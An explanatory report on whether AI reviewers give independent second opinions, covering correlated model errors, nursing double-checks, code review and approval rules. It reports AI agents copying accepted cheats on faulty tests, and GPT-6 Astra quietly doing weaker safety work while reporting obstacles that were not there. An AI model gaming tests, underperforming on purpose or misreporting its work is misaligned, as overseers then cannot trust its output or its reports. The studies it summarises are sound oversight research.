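Counting how often two models agree is a poor test of independence, because most agreement between accurate models comes from both being right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It uses multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, covering 349 and 71 models. On the first, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. On the second, the figures were 60% and 33%.

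Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but accuracy had a larger effect. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy. Some similarities could not be predicted from the company name. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

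On a yes-or-no decision there is only one wrong answer, so what matters is how often both reviewers are wrong on the same case. One measure, called error consistency, compares this with chance:

(observed overlap − expected overlap) ÷ (1 − expected overlap).

Overlap is the share of cases on which the AI and its reviewer are both right or both wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and they are independent, they would overlap on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. If they actually overlap on 91%, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The reviewer then misses 55% of the AI's errors, compared with 10% if they were independent.

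In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended this measure to questions with several wrong answers and accounted for the probability each model gave each answer. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses to a prompt. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so when one model was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time. If the same rates applied to bad proposals, one model reviewing alone would let through about 8% of them. Requiring approval from two such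 models would reduce that to about 5%, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

Models may share some errors because some cases are hard for everyone. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation among the leading models hardly changed on one dataset and fell slightly on another. But they measured difficulty by how weaker models performed, which may not reveal what makes a case hard for a strong one. The second reviewer misses most of the first one's errors, whatever the cause.

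Correlated errors can also make AIs look less independent than they are, especially in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions about future events. Part of that correlation comes from unpredictable events, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. A more independent AI could not have removed that part.

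### Why AI judges favour similar models

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models do this without an answer key, then compared the grades with the graded models' accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked more answers correct from a smaller Qwen model than from Llama-3.1-70B (71% vs. 67%), although the smaller Qwen model was less accurate on the multiple-choice versions (41% vs. 51%).

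The bias extended beyond models from the same family. All nine judges gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This need not be favouritism, because, as Kim and colleagues explain, a judge making the same mistake as another model will mark that model's wrong answer as correct. Removing the author's name from a file would not prevent this, since the reviewer can make the same mistake without knowing who wrote it.

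Kim and colleagues also found that judges tended to underrate models more accurate than themselves, because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they would have missed. An older, weaker model reviewing a stronger one could therefore raise many mistaken objections, and would still approve the mistakes the two models share.

### What a panel of models gains

An organisation might use more than two models if two are too alike. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people chose. By the formula for effective votes, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones on the main dataset.

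The unanimous verdicts are more worrying. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence, since people disagreed among themselves. But the models also shared many errors on items where at least 80% of the people agreed.

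The average correlation was only slightly lower between models from different developers (0.39) than between models from the same developer (0.44), and each of the three most similar pairs consisted of models from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering increased the average correlation across the whole panel from 0.39 to 0.46.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether adding weaker models to a panel makes it more independent. The table shows their results on 400 pairs of responses.

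| Panel | Average accuracy of members | Correlation of errors | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The small models made very different errors from the leading ones, so adding them roughly doubled the number of effective votes. But the panel with the fewest effective votes was the most accurate, because its members were much better at the task. A vote among GPT, Claude and Grok was only about one percentage point more accurate than its average member, whereas a vote among three independent judges of that quality would have been about six points more accurate. A small model might still be useful for raising objections, though most of its objections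 to a strong model's verdict would be mistaken, because it was wrong on about a third of the pairs.

A majority vote can also discard a correct answer that one member has found. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of legal questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%. When models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they could easily outvote a model that was right.

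Disagreement among AIs is therefore worth investigating even when the vote is lopsided. On Kohli's main dataset, the panel was right on 90.9% of unanimous items and 63.1% of items with a split vote. An organisation could send every split to a person instead of letting the majority decide. However, the panel split on 681 of the 1,000 items, so people would have many items to review when the material is difficult.

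### When AI agents can see one another's accepted work

In these studies, each model answered separately, but AI agents that work in teams can often see what their teammates have submitted and whether the system accepted it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on how seeing this information affects cheating. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing the design and analysis before collecting the data. Most of the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and later experiments repeated the main conditions with other models.

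Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the problem, or they could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

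Of agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid did not choose which agents saw a cheat in that experiment, so some problems may have led several teammates to cheat regardless of what they saw. But planting one accepted cheat in the record also raised the rate, from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so this behaviour depends on the model.

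Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. Other agents could still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that honest work cannot pass. Most agents still copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated. Some might have cheated anyway, because between 0% and 44% of agents in other conditions cheated with an empty record. The 44% came from agents told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

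The reviewer in that experiment ran on the same model as the agents it reviewed. The model often cheated when doing the work, but could still recognise cheating when asked to review the work. Using the same model is therefore less of a problem when the reviewer checks for a clear breach of a written rule than when both agents might make the same factual error.

Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted anything. When a warning accompanied an unlabelled cheat, 20% of agents cheated, but when the cheat was already marked "accepted", 82% did. This is a reason for a panel to circulate objections before anyone announces an approval.

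Vaid's agents produced work rather than voting on it, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to reviewers. But an AI reviewer that can see past approvals could similarly treat one careless approval as the accepted standard. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how false mathematical proofs spread among 100 agents. A platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good technique found the false ones.

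Besides collecting AI reviewers' verdicts separately, an organisation could limit the precedents they read to decisions that someone has rechecked. Reviews would then be somewhat less consistent, since reviewers use past decisions to treat similar cases alike. Starting each review in a new session may also help. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared (39% against 32%).

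### Weak work that looks complete

A reviewer may also receive a file whose author has done less than it could without saying so. OpenAI reported this behaviour in November 2026 in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a study of its model GPT-6 Astra. Researchers had noticed Astra abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. A project testing whether models sabotage work was stuck for days until the team switched to another model, according to *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that quotes the study at length.

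OpenAI then gave Astra pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. One version looked like safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

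Refusals did not explain the gap, which was still 5 percentage points without them and 4.7 after the researchers also removed cases where Astra's written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help. It shrank to 0.75 points only when they removed every case in which the reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research and considered excessive caution the simplest explanation, though it could not rule out motives that did not appear in the written reasoning.

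The effect could matter for grave decisions because they also raise ethical doubts. If an agency asks an AI to assess an irreversible release of engineered insects, the model might do a thinner analysis than it would for a routine question. Telling it to be careful might not help, since that instruction made Astra's gap 50% larger. The behaviour seems to have been much rarer in ordinary use by OpenAI staff. Astra's reasoning showed an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the true rate is higher, because Astra often withheld help in them without stating such a decision in its reasoning.

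In most of the cases that researchers first noticed, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour. Comparing Astra with another model revealed more. The agency could similarly ask two models to write the evidence file separately, then look for anything that appears in only one. This check may remain necessary with newer models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz's commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation for its next models, quotes the company as saying that they are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

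### How many errors AI reviewers find

AI reviewers also have advantages. They can read thousands of pages that no panel member has time for, and they do not get tired or bored. They also find errors that people have missed. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested models on 26 scientific papers containing 29 errors that their authors had not caught before submission. A single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found more than half of them.

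Detection rates vary widely between studies. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, inserted 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best of several AI reviewers found 27% of the errors that researchers had inserted into 115 papers. That reviewer sometimes noted an error in its working log but left it out of the final review, so a panel should be able to read the log as well as the review.

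Much of the variation in the share of errors AI reviewers find comes from the choice of model. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted 357 errors into recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. Given the same instructions, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share they found. An organisation should therefore test the model it plans to use on documents like its own.

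AI reviewers seem to do better with code when the fault is clear. *EvilGenie* (2025), which tested whether programming agents cheat, found an AI judge highly effective in unambiguous cases. Vaid's reviewer similarly had a near-perfect record. Both studies tested for one known kind of misconduct, which is easier to find than an unexpected mistake in a long argument.

Combining reviewers works better when they list problems than when they vote. Together, the systems in Litvak's study found 93 of the 100 errors, 22 more than the best one alone. A real error found by one system stays on the combined list even if the others miss it, much as a single physician could add a diagnosis that five models had overlooked. But Litvak did not count false alarms, and the combined list would include those too.

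False alarms can make an AI reviewer useless, because a panel that receives a warning about every proposal will soon stop reading the warnings. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open models whether published articles contained "clear errors". All three reported such errors in most articles, and one reported them in almost every article. A manual check of some of these claims found that a few were plausible, but others were wrong or concerned trivial slips.

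The seven errors that every system in Litvak's study missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. The mosquito panel's file has the same weakness because it leaves out the second species, and covert underperformance would tend to leave similar gaps. The AI reviewer therefore needs the original surveys as well as the file. Before it opens the file, the agency could ask it to list every species that might breed with the target. The ecologist could then check any species on the list that the file omits.

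The agency can test this arrangement far more often than it can test its human panel. It could take old evidence files, delete a relevant species from each, and count how often the writing model and the reviewing model both miss the omission. A few hundred trials would give a rough estimate of how often they share this kind of error. However, the models might behave differently in a real case, since OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested.

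## Workplace observation: medication checks and code review

Researchers have to watch people work to find out how they carry out a second check, whereas an agency can run an AI reviewer on hundreds of old files. They have done this mainly in hospitals, where two nurses check many medicines before a patient receives them, and in software teams, where a colleague reviews code changes. Second approvals are routine in both settings, so researchers have enough cases to count. In software, AI also now writes much of the code that people approve.

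### Primed and independent checks of medicines

When two nurses check a dose independently, the second reads the prescription and works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer, before the two compare answers. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by holding out a syringe and saying "four millilitres, as prescribed". Both nurses sign the chart after either kind of check.

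*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) measured how often nurses do primed and independent double-checks. Observers watched 298 nurses at a children's hospital give 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses did a primed check for 92.5% of these, an incomplete check or none for 6.5%, and an independent check for 1.0% (36 doses).

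Where the policy required a double-check, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. The study is evidence against primed checks. It included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether those work better.

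Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy did not require it. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these doses, and the errors were less serious. Perhaps a nurse who asks for a check because something seems wrong gives the colleague something specific to look for. It may also be that careful nurses both make fewer errors and ask for more checks.

Other evidence is limited. The review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found 13 studies, including three randomised trials, one of which was in a simulated setting. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only three of the 13 were of good quality. Of those three, one found a significant link between double-checking and errors, one found none, and one reported only how often nurses complied. An older study, cited in *Oncology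 nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. If those checks had taken as long as the ones Westbrook timed, nurses would have prevented about one error per 124 hours of checking. That may be worthwhile for chemotherapy but not for a mild painkiller.

Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 publications on why nurses skip checks or do them superficially. The reasons include interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and having no second nurse available. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. Nurses can also check the right step and still miss the error. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, this happened with 14 of the 29 errors that nurses could have intercepted at the double-check, and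 all 29 reached the simulated patient.

A panel member who reads an AI's recommendation before opening the evidence is in much the same position as the primed nurse. Both know what answer to expect, and confirming that a number looks right is easier than working it out. The panel member may be worse off, because the nurse can look at the syringe, while the panel may have only the file the AI wrote. None of the nursing studies involved AI, so this is an analogy, but it suggests an easy precaution. Panel members could record a judgment before seeing the AI's, just as the second nurse could write down a dose before hearing the first nurse's.

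### How people review code written by AI

In software, a colleague usually reviews a pull request before anyone merges it into the shared code. AI has greatly increased the number of these requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests made by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests had tripled since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle.

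| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Nearly all of the decline was in reviews with a written comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but handled the extra work by approving about twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention, which now had to cover far more code. A reviewer may read code thoroughly and approve it without comment, but the company has no record of when this happened.

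Reviewers did not rush the AI-written changes they looked at. He and colleagues found that, after adjusting for author, month and size, these changes took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging and drew about 9% more human comments.

Open-source projects, where anyone can propose a change, provide larger datasets. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents. They found no recorded review for 61%, review only by AI for 23%, and some visible human participation for 16%. The low rate of human participation reflects the projects more than the use of AI. Within projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, human participation was almost equal, at 30.1% for agents' changes and 30.8% for people's.

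About 26% of human reviewers' comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a test, compared with under 2% of their comments on changes written by people. Someone who steers the agent this way is partly an author of the change, and so is a less independent reviewer of it.

The same problem makes it hard to tell whether independent review is becoming more or less common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, analysed 2,860 open-source projects and recorded who reviewed each change. In their table, they count the developer who gave an agent its task as the author of the agent's changes.

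| Who reviewed the change (average across projects) | Written by an agent | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| No human | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Counted this way, someone other than the author reviewed 25.4% of agents' changes and 48.0% of people's. If the agent is considered the author instead, the developer who gave it the task counts as a reviewer, and the figure for agents' changes rises to 65.5%. The first interpretation matches GitHub's rule that this developer's approval does not count, and it is safer for high-consequence decisions.

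### Whether reviewers get used to approving

Agarwal and colleagues also found that projects became more careful with agents' changes. The share of agents' merged changes that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the rate for people's changes. The median time to merge an agent's change rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours, though people's changes still took about eight hours.

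Individual reviewers, by contrast, seem to have become more lenient with agents' code as they reviewed more of it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code over seven months. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell by half. Comments per review fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise, so these reviewers had not become more lenient in general. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a further analysis of data from the same collection, found that the rise in approval of agents' code persisted after accounting for the date and the size of the code change.

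Yu and colleagues think habituation fits the pattern best, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. But the agents received updates during those months, and better code deserves more approvals and fewer comments. Without a separate measure of the code's quality, the data are not enough to tell habituation from a response to better code. The two findings are also compatible, since a project can send more changes to a reviewer while its experienced reviewers look less closely at each one.

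### Defects that turn up later

The best test of a review is whether the changes it approves later need fixing. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) counted how often a merged change needed a fix within 30 days. Human annotators and an AI judge verified that the later change repaired the earlier one. Fixes were needed for 3.7% of agents' changes and 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

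He et al. found no such deterioration at their company. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, even as human review decreased. The two results are hard to compare because programmers can fix a fault without reversing the whole change, and because the open-source data end in mid-2025, when agents were weaker. He et al. treat their result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that such measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

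In the open-source data, the agent that wrote the faulty change also wrote the fix in about 70% of cases. This is efficient if the fault is obvious, but an agent that has misunderstood what the code is for may well repeat the mistake in its fix.

### AI as the first reviewer, and sometimes the only one

Meta has gone further than the company that He and colleagues studied. Its RADAR system reviews low-risk changes and can merge some of them with no human review at all. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that it had reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. A change typically has to pass several filters:

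1. Fixed rules exclude certain code, such as code subject to US financial-reporting law.
2. A statistical model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident, and the change must fall below a set level of risk.
3. A language model reads the code. It must find no sign of risk and rate its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.

Changes from automated sources then wait for a set delay, during which a person can still reject them. For its AI coding agent, Meta also looks at the track record of each type of task and excludes any type that caused an incident in the previous 60 days.

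Engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and those RADAR reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. Much of that difference must come from selection, because RADAR is designed to pick the safest changes and leave the rest to people. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not causal. Meta could learn more by sending a random sample of RADAR's approvals to human reviewers, without telling them about the approval, and counting the problems they find.

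Unlike the mosquito agency, Meta can usually reverse a bad decision quickly, and it can estimate risk from its long record of incidents.

Adding an AI reviewer does not necessarily reduce people's work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after open-source projects adopted GitHub's Copilot as a reviewer, their maintainers wrote more review comments and handled more pull requests. People also submitted substantially more pull requests in the first month, possibly because first reviews came faster.

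### What reviewers say about their work

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and interviewed 24 others. Of the 322 who answered questions about how their reviewing had changed, 71% said it had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. More than half said they now put more effort into checking that a change addresses the right problem. Those who used AI for reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up.

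Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries when they would spend time on an AI-written change. Most wanted a limited change with a stated reason, real evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. They did not object to AI as such. A panel could set similar conditions for accepting an AI-written proposal for review.

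Surveys are a good way to learn about burdens and motives, which leave few traces in company records, but they are poor evidence of whether reviews work, because people can't report errors they failed to notice. The developers might have reported a shift to "higher-level concerns" because AI now handles minor issues and they think harder about design, or because they no longer read most of the code. Only 9% of those invited took part, and those too busy to review carefully may have been less likely to respond.

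### How an organisation can audit its own reviews

One simple measure is how often the second review changes the decision. A rate near zero might mean that the proposals are excellent or that nobody is checking. Yu and colleagues recommend re-examining cases when one reviewer has approved a long run of them. This is reasonable, but a long run doesn't prove carelessness. If 95% of proposals are good, even a perfect reviewer has a 36% chance of approving the next 20 in a row.

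Review time is useful mainly for identifying reviews that were too quick. A panel member who approves a forty-page file after four minutes has not read it properly, but one who keeps it open for two hours may not have been reading all that time. The time between submission and review is even less informative. In Yu's data, it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments declined, and the increase was probably time the changes spent waiting in a queue.

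Planting errors directly tests whether people notice problems. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff worked through a simulated drug administration with eight hazards and found or avoided a median of six. Only 55% noticed that the patient had a documented allergy, and the median participant performed one of the seven steps of the double-check. Such tests are most useful for finding which kinds of error people miss, because small tests give only a rough estimate of the overall detection rate. If a panel catches 15 of 20 planted errors, its true detection rate could plausibly be between about 50% and 90%.

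An organisation can also plant errors to test whether its second approver makes a separate judgment. It could put the error in the AI's summary but leave the original records correct, so that reviewers are likely to catch it only if they open the records. Showing the AI's recommendation to only half of the reviewers would help measure how much it influences them. These tests need practice files or a reliable way to remove the error before anyone acts on it.

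Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that an independent auditor choose a piece of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, they would have to stop that work until they could. Bodkin and colleagues argue that such audits are becoming necessary because code output in leading open-source AI projects has risen while human review comments per line have fallen. They have not yet shown that the audits reduce errors. An audit would expose a panel that had approved a file without understanding it, but not one that had carefully studied a false file.

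### Two committees for the same paper

A committee's consistency can be measured even when nobody knows the right answer. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, did this in 2014 by sending about 170 of its 1,678 submitted papers to two separate committees. According to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), the organisers divided the reviewers at random and accepted a paper if either committee wanted it. They repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021. The reviewers did not know that a second copy of the paper existed, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

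In 2021 the two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers. Because a selective conference rejects most papers, that disagreement affects a large share of the acceptances. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, then out of every 100 submissions, each accepts 11.5 that the other rejects, which is nearly half of the 25 it accepts. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would disagree on 37.5%, so the real committees did better than chance.

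An organisation could run the same experiment with past proposals, or with a second panel for each new one. For irreversible actions, it should reverse the conference's rule and proceed only if both panels approve. The second panel should work from the original records, at least in the experiment, so that a mistaken AI brief cannot lead both panels to the same decision.

### Why observation can mislead

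People often reserve extra checks for difficult cases, which can make a useful check look harmful. Suppose nurses double-check only difficult doses, which go wrong 10% of the time without a check and 5% with one. Easy doses go wrong 2% of the time. A researcher who compared checked doses with unchecked ones would find error rates of 5% and 2%, and might conclude that checking causes errors when it halves them. At Meta, selection has the opposite effect and makes the AI look better than it is, because the easy cases go to RADAR. Researchers can adjust for differences they have recorded, such as the type of drug or the size of a code change, but not for a nurse's unrecorded hunch that something is wrong.

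Choosing at random which cases receive an additional, independent check would solve much of this problem without removing any existing safeguard. It would still miss errors that people prevent before the check begins. A programmer may test a change more carefully because a colleague will read it. On the mosquito panel, the ecologist might mention the second species to the proposer before the panel meets, and the proposer might withdraw the plan. The minutes would show no refusal or changed vote, even though the prospect of review had prevented an irreversible mistake. A record of withdrawn and amended proposals, with the reasons, would capture some of these cases.

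## Rules and standards: when a second person is required and whether AI may be one

The hospital policy that Westbrook and colleagues studied required two nurses to check certain doses, but it rarely produced two independent checks. Rules outside hospitals, too, usually specify how many people must approve an action, but less often how independently they must judge it, and seldom whether an AI can be one of them.

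### Two people for a face match in the EU

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires two people for one kind of AI, remote biometric identification systems. These recognise people without their involvement, for example by comparing a face on camera with a database of faces. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act calls them "natural persons", the legal term for human beings, so an AI cannot be one of the two. The rule does not cover one-to-one checks that people are who they say they are, such as unlocking a phone with a face.

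The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match in these settings can do great harm, and police have wrongly arrested people after face matching. A stadium that lawfully uses such a system to turn away banned fans could therefore need two people to verify a match when a police force does not.

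Police face other limits, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out in the consolidated text. To search recorded footage for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must ask within 48 hours for authorisation from a court or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding. They need no authorisation for a first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. The authorisation requirement separates duties, but the court or authority assesses whether the search is justified, not whether the match is correct. The Act also forbids police to base a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on such a match, though one officer's check might be enough to satisfy this rule.

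These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, along with the Act's other duties for high-risk AI systems. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, reports that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, moves the start date to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The earlier date applies to biometric identification because it is on the Act's list of standalone uses. The amendments left the wording of Article 14 unchanged.

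The Act does not define "separately". The main official explanation, recital 73 in the Act's preamble, allows the two people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. It adds that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that an automatic record of the separate verifications in the system's log could be sufficient. The recital does not require the second person to work without seeing the first person's answer. An organisation could argue that a second verifier who sees "confirmed by Officer A" on the screen, looks at the images and agrees has verified the match separately. A stricter reading would require independent judgment. This matters because second readers in English breast screening agreed more often when they could see a colleague's decision to recall.

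Two verifiers who never communicate can still make the same error. Both compare the camera image with the same photo, which the system selected from a large database because the faces look alike. If the camera image is blurred, both may accept the same lookalike. An organisation could reduce this risk by showing one verifier several similar faces without revealing which one the system ranked first, or by asking that verifier to check whether the person could have been where the camera image was taken. Article 14(5) does not require either measure.

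The log must record when someone used the system, which database it searched, the image that led to a match and who verified the result. The Act's minimum list does not include what each verifier saw beforehand or how long they looked, so the log will not be enough to judge how well they did their job. Organisations must keep logs for an appropriate period of at least six months, but a wrongly identified person may take longer than that to discover what happened.

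The rest of Article 14 applies to high-risk systems generally, including those that assess job applicants or people seeking credit. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on AI. These provisions set no number of overseers, so one competent person can provide the required oversight.

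However, an organisation cannot avoid the Act's stricter requirements by adding a reviewer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on a system's purpose, which human involvement does not change. The draft also treats several AI agents that jointly influence a decision as a single system. It would be sensible for the mosquito agency to count an AI that writes the evidence file and another that reviews it as one system, although the draft deals only with classification.

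### Dual authorization in security standards

NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, lists separation of duties and dual authorization as different controls. The first, AC-5, requires an organisation to identify duties that different people must hold and to set access permissions accordingly. For example, the people who manage access to a system should not also manage its audit records, because they could give themselves access and then delete the evidence. The second, AC-3(2), requires a system to block certain commands until two authorised people have approved them.

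US federal agencies have to use the catalogue, but that does not require them to use dual authorization. NIST's standard selections for moderate-impact and high-impact systems include separation of duties (AC-5), but none of its standard selections includes dual authorization, AC-3(2). Agencies add dual authorization where they see a need and choose which commands it covers. Private companies generally follow the catalogue by choice or because a contract requires it.

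Neither control requires independent judgment, since the need for a second person prevents an insider from acting alone even if that person knows what the first one thinks. The current edition, first published in 2020, does not discuss AI approvers. Its glossary defines a "user" as an individual or a process acting on an individual's behalf, which suggests that an "individual" is a person. On that reading, an AI agent can be a user but not one of the two individuals who authorise a command.

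SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a voluntary standard for protecting software from tampering, is more explicit. Under Level 4 of the source requirements in version 1.2, two "trusted persons" must agree to every change to protected code, and a trusted person is defined as a human whom the organisation has authorised. The two can be the author and one reviewer, or two reviewers. The standard has a separate category, trusted robots, for automation that an organisation has authorised for defined purposes. An AI reviewer can comment on a change, but its approval does not count as one of the two. The reviewer must also be able to see the full difference between the old and new code, which guards against approval based only on a summary.

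### Who may approve an AI's code on GitHub

Under GitHub's rules, an AI author can undermine a requirement for a second person. Suppose a project requires one approval for each change. A developer cannot approve a change submitted under their own name, but they can ask Copilot to write it. Copilot is then the formal author, and the developer can approve the change. The record would show an author and a separate reviewer, even though one person had both started and approved the change.

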